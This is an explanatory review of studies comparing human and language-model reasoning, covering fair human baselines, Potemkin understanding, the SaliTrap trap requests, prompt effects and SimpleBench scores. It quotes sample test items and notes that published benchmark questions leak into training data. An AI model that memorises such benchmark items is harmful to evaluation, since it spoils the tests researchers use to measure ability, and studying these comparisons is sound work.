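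3. **Fit the task to each.** People's ability to recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph collapses below a certain patch size, while the programs' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

The third condition has an equivalent for text. A model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer a question about false beliefs in the required format. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations, much as a baby may show it by staring.

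A defender of machines could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on some unknown obstacle. Firestone answers that researchers should name the obstacle, remove it and test again. One failure that remained was in image-recognition networks, which performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Limits in human eyesight couldn't explain the gap, since people did better, and neither could the answer options, since both had the same two. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, but limited that conclusion to networks of that design.

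### Nested sentences

Differences in preparation can also make a comparison unfair. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are heavy", a reader has to connect the verb with "keys" to choose "are" rather than "is", across a second clause that has its own subject and verb. Earlier research had concluded that language models handle such nesting less reliably than people do.

Andrew Lampinen questioned this conclusion in a 2024 study, which *Agentic Large Language Models* cites as an example of an uneven comparison. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had to respond without any examples. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, which was still much less than the people had received. The models then did better than the people had, and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. His reanalysis of the human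 data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

A few example sentences probably showed the models what the task was rather than teaching them English grammar, and the practice may have done the same for people. The original gap was therefore poor evidence that large models can't process nested sentences.

### The charge of human-centred bias

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call mistakes of this kind *anthropocentric bias*. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two forms of it. Researchers may overlook or dismiss an ability because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, or they may hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

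The first form would include denying that a model can reason about beliefs merely because it uses a general mechanism for detecting mismatches to do so. The second form resembles what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but seldom ask how researchers chose and scored the human equivalent.

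*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this to grammar. Linguists usually ignore people's slips when they assess what people know, but they may expect a model to be almost perfect. If something specific disrupts a model's grammar, such as interference between competing circuits, it may be reasonable to discount some of the model's errors too. Alternatively, people's performance may be closer to their competence than linguists assume, in which case people's errors should count.

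The charge is a convincing reason to judge people and models by the same standard, but it doesn't show that a model has any particular ability. Using one standard might just as easily lower our estimate of people's abilities as raise our estimate of the model's. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model also has to count all its mistakes, even those a psychologist would excuse.

### Whether models make a different kind of mistake

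A better reason to treat people and models differently is that their mistakes may differ. People's mistakes tend to fall into a few kinds that are easy to explain, and people can often correct them on reflection. If a model's mistakes don't fit this pattern, the model may be solving problems by a different process, and tests designed for people may not work on it.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The paper calls a minimal set of questions that rules out all these misunderstandings a *keystone*. Anyone who answers the whole keystone correctly must understand the concept, provided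 that any misunderstanding they could have is one that people actually have. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and could then pass the exam anyway.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model's definition was right, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one correctly. It also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time. (The paper gives this as 55%, on a scale where guessing scores 100%.)

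Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a test that a person can pass only if they can use the concept, and the test they choose is stating the concept's definition. But many students can recite a definition that they can't apply. To show that the models fail in ways people don't, one would need to give the same tasks to people who can define the 32 concepts.

In the best example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The paper calls this incoherence. If a person noticed their own bad rhyme afterwards, we would probably call it a slip and take the noticing as a sign of competence.

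Direct comparisons of mistakes give mixed results:

- In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect made both people and models more or less accurate, in similar ways.
- *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar mix of error types in people and models, but order affected the models less, and less consistently.
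- *CogBattery* (2026) adapted 13 kinds of psychology experiment for 54 open models. It found that a model can respond to a change in conditions in the same direction as people while making different errors.
- In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, people tended to take the riddles literally, while models tended to look for inventive answers.

Models' mistakes are therefore neither wholly human nor wholly alien, and the answer depends on the task and on what researchers compare.

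### Puzzles with several right answers

People and models might also use different processes when both succeed. To study this, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, used 100 puzzles with three to eight correct solutions each. A maze, for instance, might have four equally short paths to the goal. The researchers compared the solutions 104 people chose with those from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered each puzzle 100 times.

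Their measure of variety is normalised entropy. If a solver chooses solution *j* with probability p_j, and there are *k* solutions, it is

−Σ p_j log₂ p_j / log₂ k

The score is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across the solutions. If half the answers to a four-solution puzzle use one solution, a quarter use a second, a quarter use a third and none use the fourth, the score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The table gives the average score for each kind of puzzle.

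| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Find a shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Place rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Find a safe cell or a mine in Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Place a digit in a Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

People's choices varied more than any model's on every kind of puzzle. The models' choices resembled each other more than they resembled people's. On average, 45% to 54% of a model's answers would have to change to match the human pattern, compared with 32% to 38% to match another model's.

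The comparison of variety is imperfect because it sets 104 different people against one model answering 100 times. One person given the same Sudoku 100 times might also pick the same cell nearly every time, so the variety among people may come from differences between individuals. But this doesn't explain why models from three companies tended to favour the same solutions, when three people picked at random would often choose different ones. Flipping the board also changed the models' choices greatly but had little effect on people's, which suggests that the models' choices depended more on where a solution lay on the board.

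The study also compared which puzzles were hard for people and for models, using people's response times and the number of tokens models used for reasoning. Within one kind of puzzle, the two measures largely agreed, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across kinds, they differed: people took longest on the arithmetic puzzles, but models used the fewest tokens on those and the most on mazes. A study that used only Sudokus would miss this difference.

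The conditions differed too. People had two minutes and up to four attempts, with feedback after a wrong one, while models had one attempt. Wang and colleagues excluded eight of the 112 people who finished, under rules that included a limit on how many puzzles a person could skip, give up on or run out of time for. They also removed all wrong answers before comparing choices, so the study can't show whether people and models make different mistakes.

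This result is still good evidence that the models choose solutions differently from people. But the models solved at least 98% of the puzzles, compared with 90.5% for people, so using a different process didn't keep them from solving the puzzles. An unusual pattern of errors may also be a sign that a model uses a different process, but more evidence is needed to show that the process can't do the task.

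### What a fair human score requires

Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without. Some tests use a human score from earlier research. *CogArena* (2026), which gives models psychology experiments, does this, but warns that its picture-recognition task is probably easier than the original. People would probably beat the earlier score on the new version, so the comparison makes the models look better than they should.

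Whether models outscore people can depend on how the people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about pictures, each with two possible answers. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. On a subset of the questions, restoring the original choice of up to five answers lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.

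People therefore need to be tested with the same wording, answer format and scoring as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, adds that people should get the same instructions, examples and tools, and suggests testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Testing specialists would answer a different question, so readers need to know who took part. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

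Readers also need to know how hard people tried. A tired participant who clicks through a survey isn't comparable to a model that reasons for several minutes. Researchers can report the pay and the time limit, and include separate questions to check attention. They can reasonably exclude people who fail those checks, but excluding people for doing badly on the test itself raises the human score.

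The human score also depends on how researchers combine answers. In the car-wash survey, 71.5% of people were right, but a majority vote among five people drawn at random would be right about 86% of the time. A paper could report either figure as "human performance", but only the first is comparable to a model's average over single runs.

Selecting items by people's success has the same effect as selecting people, and it affected the human score on CORE-100. Suppose that people and a model are both right 80% of the time on every item in a large pool, and that all their mistakes are due to chance. A tester asks five people about each item and keeps it if at least four are right. Exactly four are right on 41.0% of items and all five on 32.8%, so people's score on the items that remain is

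(0.410 × 0.8 + 0.328 × 1) / (0.410 + 0.328) = 0.89, or 89%

If the tester then keeps only the items the model got wrong, the test will show people at 89% and the model at 0%. With new people and a new run of the model on the same items, both would score about 80%.

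## Experiments on whether the ability is missing or unused

Several groups have followed Firestone's advice to remove a suspected obstacle and test again. They change the test conditions for questions that a model fails and check whether it then answers correctly.

### What a recovery shows

Suppose a model advises someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. If it says "drive" when given room to write out its reasoning, it must already have had the knowledge it needed, because the extra room adds no information about cars. If it says "drive" only after the tester adds "remember that the car has to be there", the tester has supplied the step that the model had failed to take.

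In Jo's first car-wash study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered "drive" when given the question alone. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself in 95% of the trials. The model therefore had the information that washing a car requires the car. But as Jo acknowledges, the follow-up question pointed directly to the problem, so the correction doesn't show that the model could have found the problem unaided. Whether the model had the ability depends on whether "ability" means having that information or recognizing when it matters.

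Some failures also disappear by chance when a tester asks again, so a careful study repeats the original prompt alongside the changed one. Like the matched pairs, such a study needs questions with the opposite answer.

### SaliTrap

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with 28 amusement park game tokens, each with a face value of 10 yuan, and asks how much to pay after a discount. The right response is to say that the supermarket won't take the tokens. Other requests involve carrying sand in an open funnel, or studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam taken the day before yesterday. The requests contain six numbers on average, which can prompt a model to start calculating.

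A model wrote most of SaliTrap's items from examples by experts. The set includes only items that made a strong model fail, and did so again in most of five further runs. Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap therefore exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The four models used to select the items (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also among the 12 tested, which probably lowered their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 still had the best score, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of its answers, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the worst, at 8.8%.

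To avoid the trap, a model had to object early and decline to do the calculation. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent. The last column, calculated from the first and third, shows how often a model complied anyway after noticing the problem early.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Failed outright | Noticed early but complied | Complied, of those that noticed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
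| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 31.1 | 13.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 32.4 | 21.7 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 49.4 | 22.9 | 45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 59.7 | 16.1 | 40 |

(The first three columns add up to almost 100%, which leaves no room for answers that noticed the problem late. The "failed outright" figures probably include those, although the paper defines them as answers with no objection at all.)

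Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complies 86.2% of the time "even after explicitly recognizing the trap". That figure compares only different kinds of failure, because it leaves out every answer in which the model recognised the trap and declined. With those answers included, GLM-5.1 still complied more than half the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 complied only about a fifth of the time.

Some of this compliance may also be reasonable. A reply that says "the shop won't take tokens, but with real money you would pay 250 yuan" does the shopper no harm. The scoring rule counts a result that assumes the tokens are valid as a failure, even if the model has just warned that they aren't, so it partly measures how models handle hypothetical questions.

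### Testing the claim about elicitation

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". Their main evidence comes from retesting four of the models on items where they had noticed the trap but complied. The first prompt warned that the task might be impossible, and the second said that the question was a trap. The third removed the story and asked the model to judge a single statement, such as that a slotted spoon can't hold water. With the second and third prompts, each model gave a fully correct response at least 90% of the time. With the first, the rates ranged from 60.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98.8% for GLM-5.1.

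Chance alone is unlikely to explain rates this high, but the experiment covered only answers in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it was no surprise that the model knew about it. For DeepSeek-R1, such answers came from 16% of the items, and the retest left out the 60% on which it had failed outright. Wu and colleagues also report no false statements mixed in with the true ones in the third prompt, so a model that agreed with everything would have passed.

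Another of their experiments is better evidence because it used all 1,145 items. They told two models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. Outright failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evidently the models could object to nearly every item when told to look for a problem. But they avoided the trap in only 57.4% and 42.5% of their answers, so most of the rest raised the problem too late or complied anyway. SaliTrap has no matching requests that are possible, such as paying with real money, so these results can't show whether the instruction would also make a model object to sensible plans.

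The claim is convincing about facts, since it would be strange if these models didn't know that supermarkets refuse game tokens. It is less convincing about the ability to notice during a calculation that a fact rules out the plan, because a prompt that tells the model to check supplies that step. Retesting the 207 items that all 12 models failed, this time with neutral prompts, would be a harder test of the claim.

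### A template that worked alone

The STAR template, which helped Claude with the car-wash question, is closer to a neutral change because its steps would suit almost any practical question. It comes from advice on job interviews and requires the model to state the situation, the task, the action that would achieve the task, and the result.

With STAR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 17 of 20 trials. Jo found that telling it only that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Giving it facts about the user instead, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the score only to six. In the STAR trials, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. STAR seems to have worked by making the model state the goal before it chose an action, which the extra facts didn't do.

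In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then tested STAR on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials. Jo also put the template inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. There, the model scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model give its conclusion before it reasons. In a separate test by hand, one of Claude's answers began with "Short answer: Walk", filled in the template, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. But in the 20 trials that scored zero, the responses never mentioned this requirement, so reaching the right conclusion too late can't explain those failures. The long prompt also told Claude to play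 a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either instruction could have shortened the reasoning.

Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested without the template, so STAR may have contributed little to its perfect score. The follow-up does show that the surrounding instructions can lower the same model's score on the same question from 100% to zero. Someone who tested only the coaching product would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem, and testing the short prompt alone wouldn't have revealed the product's failure.

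Neither study included errands on which walking is right. When Li and colleagues tried comparable prompts on matched pairs, almost none of them helped.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

Developmental psychologists call anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability being tested a *task demand*. For example, a child who understands a story may still fail a question about it because they forgot the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models. In an arithmetic test, turning a sum into a story about apples adds a task demand, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

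Researchers posed the same problems in two ways and compared the results. To test grammar, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. The second method requires the model to understand a question about grammar, in addition to having learned the grammar. For puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, they had the model write its own answer, and separately compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer and the tempting wrong one.

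Models did better when the demands were lower, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank conclude that demanding tests can hide the abilities of weaker models, much as they do with young children.

A weak model can score higher when choosing between two answers than when writing one, even if it has no hidden ability. A model that understood nothing would be right about half the time if it picked at random, but almost never if it had to write the answer. A very able model would be right nearly every time with either method, so the gap would shrink as models improved. The grammar test is better evidence because guessing gives 50% with either method.

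Producing an answer is sometimes easier for models than choosing one. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers, perhaps because the study's designers had made the wrong options tempting.

Earlier research found that models understood very simple statements less well than people did. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that this research overestimated people and underestimated models. Llama-2-70B was right nearly every time when it was tested on the probabilities it assigned instead of its written answers. People and the weaker models had trouble with the same questions, which invited a reasonable inference beyond what the statement said.

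Researchers can also do the reverse and add a demand to a task that a model already does well. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models do arithmetic while they answered questions about sentences. Some models then misread implausible sentences as meaning something more likely. A model might read a sentence in which a man bites a dog as if the dog had bitten the man. These models had understood the same sentences without the arithmetic, so they clearly had the ability. SaliTrap's requests also combine a question about meaning with a calculation, so some failures on it may have a similar cause.

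### Answers with and without written reasoning

Turning on a model's reasoning mode gives it no new facts, so a model that succeeds only with reasoning on already had what it needed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. With reasoning on, Claude's accuracy on the hard questions about the very complex sentences rose from 18.0% to 58.8%. For sentences that described unlikely events, it rose from 15.6% to 60.8%.

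The paper attributes the remaining errors to "fundamental structural processing limitations". That is a strong conclusion, given that changing a single setting had more than tripled the score and another change might raise it again. Reasoning didn't help everywhere, though. On medium questions about the simplest unlikely sentences, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5%.

Tests of theory of mind also give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) makes its cleanest comparisons with two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. On a test called HiToM, reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised the larger one's from 58.6% to 68.0%. On another test, ToMATO, it lowered both models' accuracy. Wrong answers on HiToM tended to come with longer reasoning. This may mean that long reasoning causes errors, or just that models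 write more when a question is hard.

Written reasoning can also show how a model loses a right answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on altered definitions of technical terms, made for instance by deleting an essential part. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model filled in the missing part. In other cases it noticed a problem, dismissed it and accepted the definition, much like the models that saw SaliTrap's traps and complied. The researchers picked these cases because reasoning had failed, so they don't show that reasoning does more harm than good. The researchers also concede that people would find some of the changes hard to spot.

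If a model fails an item without reasoning but gets it right with reasoning, that is good evidence that it has the ability, while failing even with reasoning is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Before models could follow written instructions well, researchers had another way to find out why a model failed. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a little extra training on the adversarial items and then tested it on new ones. They describe three outcomes:

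- **The gap closes, and the model still does well on ordinary items.** The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
- **Nothing changes.** The model has a weakness that a few examples can't repair.
- **The model gets worse on ordinary items.** The two sets probably differ in some systematic way, and the model may have learned a new shortcut.

They tried this on small networks trained for natural language inference, the sentence-pair task used in SNLI. One adversarial set added the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The addition doesn't change the correct answer, but the networks had learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. One network, ESIM, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and adversarial items, compared with the hundreds of thousands in its original training. It had failed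 because its original training included no such sentences. Misspelled words remained a problem after the extra training, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters.

A third set, which seemed to test reasoning about numbers, shows why a closed gap needs checking. ESIM also closed this gap with 100 examples, but got worse on ordinary items. It probably had not learned to reason about quantities so quickly. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the set. For example, about a third of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral".

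The passages about quarterbacks with an added misleading sentence gave a similar result. After 400 examples, a system called BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap but did worse on the original passages. The misleading sentence always came last, so the system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

Later studies ran into the same difficulty. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested reasoning about tables and found that training a model on up to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered items but worsened them on the originals. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes the concern that such training fits a model to quirks of the adversarial set, and proposes changes to the method.

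Training also differs from a change of prompt because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. The number of training examples is a rough guide to which has happened. A hundred examples are unlikely to teach a general skill from nothing, but they can easily teach a trick, as Nezhurina and colleagues found with the problem about Alice's brothers.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes models that pass the obvious test of a concept and then fail to apply it. This is the reverse of the cases so far, in which a model fails a test and then passes an easier version. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would work, but GPT-4o gave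 an invalid one.

They also tested whether models judge their own examples consistently. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to what it had written. The table gives the percentage of errors on each task for concepts the model had defined correctly, and then how often the model disagreed with its own examples. The paper doubles the figures in the first and last columns, so the table shows half the published values there.

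| Model | Recognise an example | Write one | Edit one | Disagrees with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6 |

The last column is the most direct evidence on whether an ability is missing or unused. When GPT-4o rejects its own example, it has applied the concept correctly at least once, either in writing the example or in judging it. Its failures therefore seem partly due to unreliable use of an ability it has. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted its own examples but got half of the edits wrong, which fits either a stable misunderstanding or editing tasks that were hard for some other reason.

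Because a definition is a weak test, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to some questions about examples before they credited a model with a concept. They then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions correctly. Models that had only given a correct definition got all ten right for 19% of concepts, and those that had also answered four example questions correctly did so for 40%. Mancoridis and colleagues call the improvement modest, but getting all ten right is a strict standard. If errors were independent, a model that answered 91% of questions correctly would meet it only about 40% of the time.

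In another experiment, models wrote questions, answered them and marked their own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues found that 31% of the marks were wrong, which gives a misunderstanding rate of at least 62% after correcting for guessing. They call this a lower bound because any disagreement means the model was wrong somewhere. In their example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marks the answer as wrong. Counting this as a failure to understand cousins seems too harsh, because Claude had just worked out the relationship.

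*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human scores and that doubling the error rates makes its results look worse. The post's own table overcorrects by also halving the error rates for writing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled. The post still expresses doubt that people would make as many mistakes, and it approves of the idea of measuring whether models agree with themselves.

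Some of the items and marks are doubtful too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page that lists individual results, includes a task about two people choosing how to dress for a date. The model had to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric, so that swapping the players would change nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both people 2 if both dressed up, 5 if both dressed down and −10 if they didn't match. This game is symmetric, but the page lists the answer as incorrect. Another item is about the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has made oneself. It requires a line of dialogue that would make it obvious that a story about an uneaten cake does *not* show the effect, which many people who can define the effect would struggle to write.

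A 2024 study, described in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, also supports the basic finding. GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text or images that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox, since people generally need to understand something before they can produce it. A correct definition or fluent text is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The error rates in *Potemkin Understanding* are less certain than this general point.

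### When a failure counts as a real limit

Researchers have no agreed test for when a failure shows a missing ability, but these experiments suggest what such a test should require.

1. **The failure survives rewording.** It should appear in new versions that nobody has tried on a model beforehand. The failures on the altered puzzles of Malek and colleagues only partly met this requirement, since retelling the puzzles helped.
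2. **It survives reasoning time.** The model should have a reasoning mode, a clear question and a format that suits it. If it then succeeds, the earlier failure was one of performance.
3. **It survives training on examples.** If a hundred examples close the gap, the cause was probably the training data. The new test items should differ in form from the examples, or the model may pass by means of another shortcut.
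4. **It recurs across model families.** The families should include some whose failures played no part in choosing the items.
5. **Its wrong answers are predictable.** A theory of the failure should say which wrong answer the model will give, as when a model that ignores the number base answers 123 instead of 134.
6. **There is an explanation of the mechanism, with evidence for it.** Wu and colleagues offer a formula in which each added number pulls the model further from noticing the trap. It implies that scores fall as numbers are added, but only because it assumes that pull. They say themselves that it isn't a general account of how models process prompts.

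The first three requirements help to separate a missing ability from an unused one. The last two show what causes a failure, but not whether the ability is missing. For example, people's answers to the Moses question are highly predictable, but that doesn't mean they don't know who built the Ark.

Claude's failure on the car-wash question doesn't meet the second requirement, because Claude answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a short reasoning template. SaliTrap's failures occur in models from many companies, and the wrong answers are easy to predict. But a general instruction to check the task removes many of these failures, and nobody has reported training a model on such items. The trouble with unlikely answers that McCoy and colleagues predicted comes closer to meeting the requirements, since it persisted in o1-preview, a reasoning model. But o1-preview still decoded nearly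 half of the least likely sentences correctly, so even this result is better evidence that the model's reliability at decoding is limited than that it can't decode.

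## Old failures retested on newer models

If a failure reflects a general limit of language models, later models should fail in the same way. Anyone can check this by running a new model on an old adversarial test set. If the model passes, that is evidence against a general limit, unless the model learned the answers in training.

### Distracting sentences after 2017

In a 2017 study, Jia and Liang used distracting sentences that led a system to name the wrong quarterback. Bowman compares the best system from that study with two later ones using F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

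| System | Year | Original passages | With a distracting sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 20 |

ReasoNet was trained only on the benchmark's training passages, while BERT and XLNet were first trained on a large amount of general text. In two years, the gap to a perfect score on the altered passages fell from 61 points to 31. Bowman concludes that there is no reason to expect current systems to fail in similar ways or to a similar degree.

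The table supports the claim about degree better than the one about kind. XLNet's shortfall was still nearly three times as large on the altered passages as on the originals, compared with just over three times for ReasoNet. The newer systems were more accurate overall, but the distracting sentences still lowered their accuracy. Bowman knew of no results on this set for models released after 2019, so the table can't show whether the problem later disappeared.

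### Old failures cited as current

Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest systems. Bowman's main example is a 2020 paper in which Linzen used the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

One cause is that studies of a model's weaknesses tend to appear long after the model does. Bowman randomly sampled ten such studies from NAACL 2021, a conference on language technology. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. The median lag was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was two years. Readers of this literature will compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones.

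A newer model can score much higher on a test that an older one failed. On one version of the Winograd schemas, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%. The two models work with nearly the same code, so researchers who tested only BERT could usually have added DeBERTa with little effort.

Bowman argues that models improve fast enough to make old results misleading, and that papers citing those results often leave out which model failed. The evidence for both claims is good, at least up to 2021. These claims limit what an old result can prove, but a newer model may still have the same weakness, and researchers have to test it to find out.

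Bowman also worries that a company that can see its system working will not believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

### The case against rising scores

The opposite worry is that rising scores hide weaknesses that remain. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what models can do in general. The argument has three main premises:

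1. Published test questions end up in training data, and developers design models to score well on well-known benchmarks.
2. Few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score predicts good results on useful tasks.
3. Adversarial tests show that models lack robust ability in many language and reasoning tasks.

Fodor supports the first premise with a result from SciEval, a science benchmark. GPT-4 answered 65% of the benchmark's published physics questions correctly, but only 26% of newly generated ones. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks.

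Most of the evidence for the third premise comes from older models. GPT-4 completely failed two of five variants of a false-belief task but was almost always right on slightly different ones. ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic fell by 70% when the prompt included irrelevant information, and it changed 20% to 40% of its answers when researchers reworded the questions. Another cited study found that BERT relied on words like "all" and "some" in inference tasks. Yet the paper appeared in February 2025 and discusses the benchmark gains of o1 and o3. It therefore compares new models' successes with old models' failures, which Bowman warned about.

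Later results have weakened two of these examples. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, reasoning models did better on edited false-belief stories. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that irrelevant clauses barely reduced accuracy once a filter had removed those that might affect the answer. But the first two premises don't depend on the age of the models, and they alone would make high scores uncertain evidence of ability even if every adversarial failure in the paper had disappeared.

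### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has a longer record than Jia and Liang's sentences. It consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. One question might describe someone dropping ice cubes into a hot frying pan every minute, then ask how many whole cubes are left. Adding up the cubes gives the wrong answer because the ice has melted.

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. According to an early version of the SimpleBench website, English speakers could score 90% or more, while the best models scored under 50%. The table shows how the scores have changed since then. The 2025 scores and the o1-preview score come from an earlier copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard. The scores for Gemini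 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 come from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the last two come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard on 8 September 2026.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 46.4 |
| o3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 |
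| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

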